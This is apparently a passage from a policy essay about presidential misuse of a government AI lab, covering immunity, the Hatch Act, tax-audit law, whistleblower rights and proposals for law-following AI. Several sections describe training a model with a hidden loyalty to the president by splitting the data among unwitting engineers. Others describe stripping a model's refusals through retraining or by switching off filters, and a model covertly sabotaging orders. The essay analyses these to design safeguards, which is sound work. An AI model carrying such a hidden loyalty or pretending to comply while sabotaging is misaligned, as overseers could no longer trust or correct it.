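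### Which of the test cases would count as official

A president who ordered the search of sixty opponents would probably be immune from prosecution. If the president asked the attorney general to have the lab look for crimes, the request would closely resemble the conversations that the Supreme Court ruled presidents can't be prosecuted for. Prosecutors would have a somewhat better argument if the president called the lab's director instead, since the director doesn't run the Justice Department, but the president could still describe the search as a criminal investigation.

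The neutral-looking audit rule is even harder to prosecute. Choosing enforcement priorities is an ordinary part of a president's job, and the only thing wrong with this choice is its purpose, which judges may not examine.

The party campaign is more likely to count as unofficial. The Court accepted that a president may sometimes speak as a "candidate for office or party leader", and told judges to look at the content, form and context. Messages that urge people to vote for the president's party fit that role. But the president would be instructing federal employees about a federal system, which looks like official supervision. Using the government's computers would therefore give the president a stronger claim to immunity than borrowing a donor's computers for the same messages.

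Training the model to be secretly loyal to the president might not break any specific criminal law today. The nearest offence is probably conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers using deceit to obstruct a government function. The president's lawyers would argue that instructing the head of training is part of supervising the executive branch, and the Supreme Court has described the power to "remove—and thus supervise" officials as a core power, which carries absolute immunity. If that power covered every instruction to a subordinate, hardly any official act would be only presumptively immune, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

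In the case of the private trade, the president may read the forecast for official purposes, but passing it to a relative who wants to buy shares serves no government function. Prosecutors could prove the message and the trade but might struggle to prove what the president learned in the briefing, since that evidence would come from advisers.

### The people who carry out the order

The president's immunity does not make an order lawful for the people who obey it. *(Un)lawful Orders*, by the law professor Anthony Ghiotto, explains this for soldiers. George Yin, a former chief of staff of Congress's joint tax committee, told Tax Notes (2024) that cabinet members would probably share the immunity, though lower officials might not. The Supreme Court majority didn't extend it to either group, and based it on the president's unique position.

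Two cases from the burglary of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist suggest how courts might treat the aide and the engineer. John Ehrlichman had approved the operation from the White House, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the psychiatrist's rights. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1976. On the same day, it reversed the convictions of two of the burglars, Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez, who said they had reasonably believed their White House contact could authorise the break-in.

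The engineer might use a similar defence, especially if a Justice Department memo had called the search legal. Ghiotto calls the effect of such a memo a "gloss of lawfulness". In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute CIA interrogators who had relied in good faith on the department's advice about torture. A ban on searches of named people without written grounds would make a belief that the search was legal harder to defend, because the engineer could see that the file contained no grounds.

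### Pardons, prosecutors and time limits

A president can pardon a federal crime once someone has committed it, even before charges are filed. On his last day in office, Joe Biden pardoned several relatives and officials who had not been charged. Later that day, Trump pardoned or commuted the sentences of about 1,500 people over the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In November 2025, he pardoned Rudy Giuliani, Mark Meadows and dozens of others who had helped him contest the 2020 election.

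A president can't pardon future crimes, so an aide would have to trust the president's promise of a later pardon. A pardon also carries a risk for the president, because someone who no longer risks prosecution has a weaker right to refuse to testify. But pardoning is a core presidential power, so a president who pardoned the aide to reward silence would probably be immune from prosecution for that too, unless prosecutors could prove something like a bribe.

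Even without a pardon, the aide benefits from the president's control of the Justice Department. Suppose the aide expects a 40% chance that investigators discover the search in time, a 50% chance that a later administration wants to prosecute, and a 60% chance that a jury would then convict. The chance of conviction is 12%. If the aide also thinks a pardon is 80% likely, the chance of conviction falls to 2.4%.

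Time limits also help the aide. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. For tax crimes, the *Internal Revenue Code* gives them three years, or six for certain listed offences. If an official committed an offence with a three-year limit in the first year of a presidential term, the limit would expire before the next president took office. Congress can extend a time limit that is still running but can't revive one that has expired. The lab's statute should therefore give prosecutors at least ten years, and pause the time limit while the president who gave the order remains in office.

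State prosecutors can act without the Justice Department, and a president can't pardon state crimes. But prosecutors would need to charge a state offence, such as computer trespass or securities fraud. Since *In re Neagle* (1890), federal officers have had immunity from state charges over acts that federal law authorised and that they reasonably thought necessary. An explicit federal ban on political searches would also help state prosecutors, because it would make that defence much weaker.

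Courts and bar associations can also discipline lawyers. New York and the District of Columbia both disbarred Giuliani in 2024 over false claims about the 2020 election. The threat of discipline might deter a government lawyer from writing a memo to justify the search, but it wouldn't affect the engineer, who doesn't need a licence.

### The Hatch Act

The main civil law against partisan use of the government is the Hatch Act of 1939. It bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election, and bars most of them from campaigning on duty or in a federal building. It covers staff of government-owned corporations but not contractors. If the government directed a private AI company's daily work without owning it, the act would not cover the company's engineers.

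The president and vice president are exempt from the Hatch Act. White House staff and senior Senate-confirmed officials may campaign during working hours if the Treasury doesn't pay the extra cost. The political director could therefore plan the party's strategy at the White House, but couldn't order the lab's communications team to write the messages. Anyone on that team who complied would also break the act.

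Penalties include a reprimand, dismissal, a ban on federal employment for up to five years and a fine of roughly $1,000. The Office of Special Counsel, whose head the president can now fire, investigates violations. It can bring cases against most employees before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. For Senate-confirmed officials in policy posts, it can only report to the president, who decides what to do.

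Presidents have usually done nothing when the Office of Special Counsel reported that their appointees had broken the Hatch Act. In 2019 the office recommended that Trump fire Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser who had repeatedly broken the act, but he refused. The office later found that at least 13 senior officials of his first administration had broken it. Biden's health secretary, Xavier Becerra, kept his job after endorsing a senator in an official speech. In 2024 the office announced that it would start bringing cases against White House staff before the Merit Systems Protection Board, but under new leadership in April 2025 it went back to leaving those cases to the president.

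During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Education Department replaced its furloughed employees' automatic email replies with messages blaming Democratic senators. A judge stopped the practice a month later because it violated the employees' freedom of speech. The Hatch Act hadn't prevented it, even though the messages were public and officials had sent them through the department's system.

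Some criminal laws go further and cover presidents. One makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for any person to command or coerce a federal employee to take part in political activity. It would cover an order to the communications team to write campaign messages. Another forbids officials, expressly including the president, from asking for campaign donations while in a room or building used for official duties. A rule tied to location works poorly for an AI lab, because the political director could instruct the system from a campaign office. Congress should instead ban the use of the lab's computers, models or data for campaigning, wherever the user is.

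### Section 7217 as a model for AI queries

President Nixon tried to have the IRS audit his enemies, but Congress did not make such requests a specific crime until 1998. Under section 7217 of the tax code, the president, the vice president, their staffs and most cabinet members may not ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* (2023) sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, and faces the same penalty for wilfully failing to do so.

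The request itself is the crime, so prosecutors need evidence that it was made but don't have to prove a political motive. After the IRS chose James Comey and his former deputy, Andrew McCabe, for rare intensive audits, many people suspected Trump was involved. The inspector general concluded in 2022 that the selection had been random, according to Tax Notes.

Section 7217 does not cover the attorney general, perhaps because the Justice Department's tax lawyers have to work with the IRS. When Trump said in 2025 that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, *The Section 7217 Crime of Executive Office, including President* (2025), a post on the blog Federal Tax Procedure, asked whether a president could get around the law by going through a compliant attorney general. It also asked whether a public complaint could count as an indirect request, comparing such a complaint to Henry II's outburst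 about Thomas Becket.

In January 2026 Trump, two of his sons and their company sued the IRS for $10 billion over a leak of their tax records. On May 14, during settlement talks, the advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter re 26 U.S.C. § 7217* (2026) that a deal to end audits of Trump would break the law. It argued that a request from the attorney general would still be an indirect request from the president, and that IRS staff who didn't report it could face prosecution. Five days later Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, signed a page stating that the IRS was "forever barred" from pursuing claims against Trump that predated the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s IRS Settlement Includes Dropping Tax Cases, Audits* (2026). Brandon DeBot of New York University's Tax Law Center told Lawfare that Blanche had no authority to do this, but that the IRS would be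 under immense political pressure to go along.

A prosecution under section 7217 would have had to come from Blanche's own department. Instead, the judge in Trump's lawsuit, Kathleen Williams, found on July 13 that he had sued in bad faith, because he and the agencies he controlled were not really opponents. She barred both sides from citing the settlement in later proceedings (Larson and Tillman, 2026, *Judge Rules Trump IRS Immunity Deal Has No ‘Basis in Law’*). She also sent her ruling to the New York and District of Columbia bars for disciplinary review (Rep. Larson's office, 2026, *Judge nixes Trump’s IRS-weaponization deal, says president used court for ‘political purposes’*). In September an appeals court declined to suspend the sanctions (Tillman, 2026, *Trump loses bid to pause judge's sanctions in IRS case fight*), and the government is asking it to reverse them.

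Delay could still help Trump. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner quoted by PolitiFact, expects the money at stake to be gone and hard to trace by the time a new commissioner arrives.

Section 7217 would miss much of what could happen at an AI lab. The White House would be asking the lab for the search of sixty opponents, and the IRS might never hear of it. An aide with a login wouldn't have to ask anyone. The neutral-looking audit rule names no particular taxpayer. A version for the lab could run roughly as follows:

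1. No covered person may ask anyone, directly or indirectly, to use the system to search for, rank or investigate a particular person or organisation, or to stop such work. Entering the query personally counts as asking.
2. No covered person may choose or edit a rule that selects people for audit or investigation.
3. The covered people are the president, the vice president, their staffs, all department heads including the attorney general, and anyone acting for them, such as a campaign worker.
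4. The only exceptions are written requests for background checks on consenting nominees, for work on threats to someone's life, and from the attorney general in a case that career prosecutors have already opened.
5. Any employee or contractor who receives a banned request must report it within a day to the lab's inspector general and to GAO.
6. Wilful violations, including failure to report, carry up to five years in prison, and prosecutors have ten years to bring charges, not counting the president's remaining time in office.

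The ban on choosing audit rules has a drawback, because elected leaders have a legitimate interest in enforcement priorities. They could still announce a general policy, such as more audits of large partnerships, and leave career staff to write the rules.

The immunity ruling wouldn't block prosecution of aides and lab employees under this statute, but it might block prosecution of a former president. The Supreme Court said Congress can't criminalise the use of a core power, even with a law aimed specifically at presidents, and the president's lawyers would argue that the search was a criminal investigation and therefore a use of such a power.

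Prosecutors would have two replies. The first is that Congress made tax returns confidential and gave presidents only a narrow right to see them, so punishing a president who exceeded that right would not intrude on any function the Constitution protects. The second is that although breaking a "generally applicable law" doesn't make an act unofficial, a statute written for one lab is not generally applicable. Such a statute defines what the president may do at the lab, so a search it bans might be "palpably beyond" the president's authority. No court has ruled on either argument. Ken Hughes, a historian of Nixon's presidency, told Tax Notes that the immunity ruling appeared to leave section 7217 intact, yet would have given Nixon presumptive immunity for trying to use the IRS against Democrats.

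The reporting duty is more likely to work, because it binds employees and doesn't depend on prosecuting the president. An immune president could still order them not to report, as Yin warned about the reports Congress receives on White House requests for tax data. Employees would then have to disobey the order or risk prison. If the reports went to GAO as well as the inspector general, officials the president can fire wouldn't control every copy.

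### Trading on the lab's forecasts

Several laws already forbid the private trade. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, federal officials, including the president, owe a duty of trust to the government and the public when they hold inside information. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that someone who gives such information to a relative to trade on can be guilty without being paid. A separate 2010 provision, which covers crop forecasts, bars federal employees from using inside information to trade commodity futures. Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule, after the star of a film about a stolen report on the orange harvest.

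In the closest real case, a consultant named David Blaszczak learned from a Medicare official about planned cuts in payments for medical treatment and told a hedge fund, which made millions of dollars. A jury acquitted the defendants of insider trading under the main securities law but convicted several of fraud and of taking government property. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out most of those convictions because a planned regulation isn't property. A forecast that the lab could have sold to customers looks more like property, but Congress could avoid that question by making it a crime to disclose or trade on any unreleased forecast.

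The criminal conflict-of-interest law would help less. It forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It exempts the president and vice president, and it wouldn't stop an aide from helping the president's adult relative, because it doesn't treat that relative's finances as the aide's. Officials must also report their stock trades within 45 days, but the president's brother, for example, doesn't have to.

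### Impeachment

A president's criminal immunity doesn't limit impeachment. The House can charge a president by a simple majority, and the Senate can remove one with a two-thirds vote and then bar that person from federal office. Senators may consider motive, which a criminal court must ignore, so they could condemn the neutral-looking audit rule because of the motive behind it. They also don't have to find a crime. The second charge against Nixon was largely about his misuse of federal agencies, and some of that misuse broke no specific criminal statute.

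The House can impeach quickly. It impeached Trump a week after the Capitol riot, and could in principle act before an eight-week party campaign was over. Conviction is much harder, because it takes 67 senators and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. At Trump's trial in February 2021, after he had left office, seven Republicans joined all 50 Democrats and independents in voting to convict, but the total was still ten votes short.

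## Staff who refuse unlawful orders or report them

Impeachment and prosecution come after an order has caused harm, but the lab's staff could act earlier because someone has to carry the order out. Federal law gives many employees a right to refuse an unlawful order, but that right has become much harder to enforce since January 2025.

### Refusing, resigning, delaying and reporting

An employee can refuse an order and stay in the job, as Johnnie Walters did when the White House wanted the IRS to investigate McGovern's supporters. If the employee resigns instead, the work passes to a successor. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. She and several colleagues resigned, and the next day the department found a lawyer to sign the request to dismiss the charges.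 But Sassoon had objected in a letter that the department was dropping the charges in exchange for the mayor's help with immigration policy. The judge reached a similar view and dismissed the charges permanently, so that the administration could not revive them to put pressure on Adams.

A threat to resign can achieve more than a resignation. In March 2004 James Comey, then the deputy attorney general, refused to certify that George W. Bush's Stellarwind surveillance programme was legal. Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's signature, then agreed to change it after learning that Comey and other officials, including the FBI's director, were about to quit. A mass resignation eight months before an election might have exposed the programme.

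Delay is harder to punish than refusal because it looks like caution. An engineer can always say that a model needs another month of tests. But the law doesn't protect staff who stall, and they can delay a lawful policy that voters chose just as easily as an unlawful order.

Reporting means telling someone who has the power to act, and an employee can combine it with any of the other three. An engineer who refuses an order without reporting it may only cause the order to be given to someone else.

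### What the law protects

Most civilian employees may refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 extended an older protection to rules and regulations after Timothy Rainey, a State Department employee, lost a case. He had refused to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor, because he thought the order broke a procurement regulation. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the protection covered only statutes. Congress passed the fix unanimously and Trump signed it, though Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, observe that most federal employees have never heard of it. (Sean O'Keefe, a former NASA administrator, is not the O'Keefe who proposed the default ban on government AI.)

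The right doesn't extend to the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and several other agencies. A president may also exempt any unit whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the employee is punished. A president who expected trouble from the lab's engineers might try to exempt the lab this way, so the lab's statute should rule that out.

Service members must disobey an order that is plainly criminal, and they can't use an order as a defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. Otherwise military law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment if they are wrong. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a peacekeeping mission because he believed the order was illegal. The military judge ruled that it was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.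 An order to add some examples to a model's training data would look much more like New's order than like an order to shoot prisoners.

Intelligence employees have a special procedure for reporting an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. They can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency's head must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. If it doesn't, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency's head, who may be the subject of the complaint, and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

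Contractors' employees have some protection when they report a violation of law connected with their contract, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies, and Congress wrote it to cover reporting rather than refusing. A company can also refuse, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic when it did so. *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* (Ahmadi, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled the blacklisting illegal in August 2026, writing that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation against critics. Few individual engineers could afford a similar legal fight.

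### Who decides what is lawful

These rights depend on the order being unlawful, and a president can usually find a lawyer to say it is lawful. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". The attorney general normally leaves hard questions to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of Justice Department lawyers whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. These opinions can be secret even from the people who rely on them. The White House would not let the National Security Agency's lawyers read the opinion that approved Stellarwind.

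An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees keep their legal right to refuse. Gotbaum and O'Keefe explain that neither the employee nor the boss makes the final decision on whether an order was legal. The Merit Systems Protection Board usually decides for civilians, and a military court for service members. But the board is part of the executive branch, and Executive Order 14215, read literally, binds its members too. An employee who lost there could appeal to a federal court, which the order doesn't bind, but only after months or years without a salary.

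Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that an order is unlawful, and expects the board to side only half the time with employees who are right. If fired for refusing, the engineer has a 40% chance of winning the job back. Obeying seems much safer, especially if a Justice Department opinion makes prosecution unlikely.

Reporting carries less legal risk than refusing. Whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that what they report shows a violation, even if they are mistaken. As worded, the right to refuse covers only orders that would actually require a violation. Congress could extend the reasonable-belief standard to refusals at an AI lab. It could also let the employee ask a federal judge for a ruling within days, and bar the lab from giving the task to anyone else until the judge rules.

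That would let one employee stop work by citing a legal theory. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, makes the fair point in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) that no organisation can run if people refuse its "lawful objectives and orders". The pause should therefore apply only to acts that the lab's statute explicitly bans, such as searching the records of political opponents.

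### What has happened to the protections

An employee who is punished for refusing an unlawful order or reporting one would normally go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to reverse it. Trump fired the office's head, Hampton Dellinger, by email in February 2025, although a statute allowed removal only for cause. A judge reinstated him for a few weeks, during which he persuaded the board to suspend the firing of more than 5,000 Agriculture Department employees for 45 days. An appeals court let Trump remove him on the same day the board agreed, and Dellinger then dropped his case.

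Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative, then became the office's acting head. His senior counsel, Charles Baldis, is now its permanent head, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. An engineer who refused an order would most need a 45-day suspension like the one Dellinger obtained, but a special counsel whom the president can fire is unlikely to request one in a case that embarrasses the president.

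Trump also fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, and an appeals court upheld her removal in December 2025 (Alabama Public Radio, 2025). The board had no quorum for most of that year. It now has two Republican members and one vacant seat. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* found that the two members had withdrawn from cases more than 140 times, about six times a week, which often leaves the board unable to act.

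The board didn't protect employees strongly even before Trump returned to office. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, it granted only 17% of petitions for review. Some of the rest were surely weak, but an employee deciding whether to refuse an order would still find little reassurance in that figure. A new OPM rule could bypass the board. According to AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union, the rule lets OPM declare a current employee unsuitable, order the employee's removal and then hear the appeal itself. AFGE and three other unions sued over the rule in August 2026.

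Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff whose jobs influence policy, is the change that would matter most at a lab. Staff placed in it lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board. On June 3, 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 people into it. Bednar (2026) went through the order's 229-page list of positions in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* and found mostly managers, but also epidemiologists and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The administration had first expected to move about 50,000 people, and Bednar suspects it began with senior posts to improve its chances in court.

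Reclassification may also remove the right to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that this right is in the statute on prohibited personnel practices, which excludes jobs of a "policy-determining" or "policy-advocating" character. OPM (2026) says that the protections against retaliation will continue, but that the employing agencies will enforce them instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Defense One (2026) reports that a whistleblower's complaint would go to the agency's own general counsel. At an AI lab, that lawyer would work for the director who gave the order.

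The administration argues that managers can't remove bad employees. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct. It also says that merit, not political affiliation, will decide who fills these jobs. The difficulty of removing employees is a real problem, but it doesn't explain why an agency should judge complaints about itself. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of several lawsuits, argues that Congress meant the exclusion for political appointees, not career staff.

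A president could plausibly reclassify the job of an AI lab's head of training, who decides which instructions a model will follow, and perhaps the jobs of everyone who helps write the model's rules. Whether the lab's engineers influence policy is debatable, but the administration's reading covers people who work with unpublished policy proposals. The lab's statute should preserve full protection for technical staff at every level of seniority.

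Complaints from intelligence officers have been delayed on their way to Congress at least twice. In August 2019 an officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern". Congress obtained it weeks later under heavy public pressure, and Trump fired the inspector general the next year. In May 2025 another officer complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Congressional leaders did not see that complaint until February 2026, and those nine months would be long enough to train and release a model. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it, and the complaint's extreme secrecy explains some of the delay.

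### The video on illegal orders

Employees need to know about a right before they can use it, and telling them about it has become risky. In a short video released on November 18, 2025, Senator Mark Kelly and five other Democrats in Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, told service members, "You can refuse illegal orders." Trump accused them of sedition "punishable by DEATH". In February 2026 prosecutors asked a Washington grand jury to indict all six, and the grand jury refused, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment*.

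Kelly is a retired navy captain, so the Pentagon could also threaten his rank and pension. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured him in January, began a review of his retirement grade, and warned that he might face prosecution if he continued. Kelly sued, and the government relied on the principle that troops have weaker free-speech rights because the military depends on obedience. Judge Richard Leon wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that no court had ever applied that principle to retired service members, and he blocked the punishment while the case continues.

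The Pentagon appealed. At the argument on May 7, two of the three judges seemed ready to rule for Kelly (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*). One of them, Nina Pillard, said the Naval Academy teaches its students what Kelly had said. The third, Karen Henderson, was more receptive to the government and was concerned that a senator's words carry unusual weight with troops (Reason, 2026).

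Leon's reasoning protects former service members who remind others of the law. It does much less for an engineer in uniform, who would still have weaker rights. Critics reasonably objected that the video named no particular order, so soldiers learned that they could refuse some orders but not which ones. A lab could do better by giving every new employee a one-page list of banned uses and the phone numbers of people outside the lab who would take a report.

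### South Korea, December 2024

Refusal can help stop a president within hours. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, banned political activity and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a majority of the assembly can end martial law, so Yoon had to keep its members from voting.

Several officers obstructed the operation. The officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would explain their mission. The special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the assembly members out, and that he did not obey. A unit ordered to seize the election commission's servers stayed outside after military lawyers objected. Meanwhile, members climbed the assembly's fences,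 and about two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick result to resistance by citizens and half-hearted obedience by soldiers and police.

The refusals were partial, since commanders sent troops and some soldiers broke windows to get into the assembly building. But Yoon needed hundreds of people to act at once, and they could see what he was asking of them. Crowds and cameras surrounded the building. Koreans remembered the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, when the country was last under martial law. The assembly's vote then gave hesitant officers a clear legal reason to stop. An engineer ordered to search sixty people's records would work alone, with no crowd outside and no vote to provide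 a legal reason to refuse.

### What is different at an AI lab

An AI lab's staff have an advantage over soldiers because they are harder to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. The staff were supporting a leader rather than refusing an unlawful order, but they showed that a board with full legal authority could not run the company without them.

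The leverage staff have when they refuse an unlawful order depends on how many people the task needs. Suppose forty people in the country could retrain a frontier model without being noticed, and the job takes five. A president fails only if at least 36 refuse. If 80% would refuse, eight are still willing, which is more than enough. If AI systems do most of the work and the job takes one person, all forty have to refuse. A president can therefore need engineers as a group but easily do without any one of them, and automation weakens their leverage further.

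Secrecy further weakens staff's ability to refuse or report unlawful orders. Labs divide their work for good reasons, including protection from spies, so one engineer may prepare examples, another may write the automated grader that scores the model's answers, and a third may run the tests. None of them needs to know what the whole project is for. They also can't easily share what they know, because telling a colleague without the right clearance may be a crime. By contrast, OpenAI's staff could organise in a weekend after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023 because everyone knew what had happened.

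The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a violation of federal law or a serious danger to the public from AI. It would let them complain to the Labor Department and then sue. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They wrote it for private developers, and courts don't usually read a statute as letting people sue the federal government unless it clearly says so. The bill would therefore probably help the employees of a company that ran the lab under contract, but not civil servants. California's 2025 law protecting some safety staff at frontier developers wouldn't cover civil servants either, because a state can't regulate a federal agency.

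### Refusing to train a hidden loyalty

Staff resistance is most likely to succeed against the order to train a model that secretly favours the president. Unlike the search of opponents or the private trade, that training takes months of skilled work, and the people doing it are among the few who could recognise it.

But the engineers may have no right to refuse under the Follow the Rules Act, because current law probably doesn't specifically ban such training. Few would risk their careers on the theory that deceiving the testers defrauds the government if the attorney general had issued a contrary opinion. An explicit ban would give engineers a much clearer right to refuse. Congress should put the ban in a statute, because the president could have the lab's director repeal a regulation.

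The engineer could report the order even if no law banned carrying it out, because whistleblower law also covers abuse of authority, and the order fits that description well. The engineer could take the written instructions to the lab's inspector general and, if the statute allowed it, to the team at GAO. If the work was classified, the engineer could go to prison for telling a reporter about it.

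Suppose the head of training refuses. The director moves that person to another job and asks a deputy, who agrees and divides the task among four engineers. One of them receives 3,000 examples in which the model defers to "the executive principal" and must make its answers more consistent. The engineer may think this is ordinary work on instruction-following. To spot the problem, the engineer would need to know who the principal was and why the testing team wasn't supposed to see the examples.

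A lab could make such an order harder to hide by writing down the purpose of each batch of training data, showing that statement to everyone who works on the batch, and giving the testing team all the data. It could also report the transfer or dismissal of any senior trainer to GAO, whose staff would interview that person privately. The head of training could then explain what happened before the model was finished, even after losing the job.

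Engineers have the most power over the first model made personally loyal to the President, because later models could inherit that loyalty without anyone giving another order that a person could refuse. The statute could slow this by requiring several named employees to read and approve the training data for every new model, without help from the model being replaced.

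## AI systems built to refuse unlawful instructions

As AI systems take over the lab's work, fewer employees will be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. Congress could require the systems themselves to refuse such orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that exercise government power. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can.

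### Henchmen and law-following systems

The article compares two kinds of system, both loyal to their user. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would bring its user trouble, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. If an aide gave a henchman the list of sixty opponents, it would run the search and might advise the aide on how to hide it. Developers design a law-following AI to refuse illegal acts even when nobody would find out.

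Human agents have no legal duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and AI systems could be built to follow a similar rule. An AI system is not currently a legal person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. One proposal would give AI systems legal duties without giving them rights. Offences that depend on intent would be hard to apply, since people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. A statute for the lab could avoid that problem by banning observable acts, such as opening a named person's tax return without a judge's order.

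The system would not have to obey every law. Under the proposal, the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law take priority, and laws against jaywalking matter much less. The system would also sometimes have to take legal risks, because it would be useless if it stopped at every doubt. Congress could allow less risk when the possible harm is greater. For example, the system might make a routine purchase unless a court would probably object, but refuse to open a senator's records if it found even a one-in-ten chance that the search was illegal.

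To estimate the chance that an instruction is unlawful, the system could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it across the whole government. One proposal is that it instead predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. It would be least reliable on questions that courts rarely hear, including many about secret surveillance.

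O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund the government's use of an AI agent only if the government first shows, by a test Congress specifies, that the agent follows the law. *Law-Following AI* adds that Congress could cancel the legal effect of any official act traceable to an untested system. A taxpayer selected for an audit by such a system could then have the audit thrown out, but the rule would not help with leaked files. GAO should run the test, because otherwise a director who wanted a system that would obey unlawful orders could certify it.

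Congress could write the condition into the annual defence authorization bill. The condition would have to cover civilian departments too, or a president could run the search from one of them. Any separate bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Refusing, warning, asking and reporting

A system that receives an unlawful instruction can respond in several ways. For the search of sixty opponents, they would work as follows:

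1. Refusing. The system leaves the records closed and tells the engineer why.
2. Warning. The system tells the engineer that the search looks unlawful, but runs it if the engineer insists.
3. Asking for authorization. The system waits for an approval that the statute requires, such as a judge's order.
4. Reporting. The system alerts someone outside the chain of command, such as the inspector general, whether or not it also refuses.

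A warning from an AI system wouldn't prevent an engineer from running an unlawful search, but it would make it hard for the engineer to tell a jury later that the search had seemed legal. Having the system ask for authorization suits acts that are lawful with the right approval, including most searches of records. Outright refusal suits acts that no approval could make lawful, such as using government data to write campaign messages.

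Reporting is the riskiest response to leave to a model's judgement, because a mistaken report could expose a real investigation or accuse an innocent employee. The separate software that alerts Congress could also send these reports, whenever an event listed in the statute occurs. The system should also never pretend to comply while doing the job badly, because officials could not rely on a system that secretly sabotaged orders, even if only bad ones.

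### Who controls the refusals

Developers get a model to refuse instructions in three main ways. They write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. They train the model by rewarding answers that fit the specification. They can also add filters, separate programs that read instructions and answers and block some of them.

A specification for government use should contain rules that a system can apply without guessing at motives. For example, the system must not open a named American's records without a valid court order, write messages that urge people to vote for a party, or help train another model to favour a person over the law. The specification should also prevent anyone, including the president, from waiving these rules by telling the system to ignore them.

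The public should be able to read the rules an AI system follows. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the company told *Time* that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". A citizen who reads it therefore can't be sure how much of it applies to a model the military uses.

At a federal lab, the president's appointees would control the specification, the training and the filters. They could switch off a filter in minutes, rewrite the specification in an afternoon and retrain the model soon afterwards. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes work to retrain models to answer legitimate questions from military users that ordinary models refuse. An owner could use the same methods to stop a model from refusing unlawful instructions.

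A refusal therefore holds only if the owner can't change the model alone. The multi-key lock on model changes would also have to cover the filters and the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Even then, an aide could take the records to a different model. Searching sixty people's tax returns doesn't require the most capable model, so the lock on the data matters at least as much as the model's refusal.

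### Anthropic and the Defense Department

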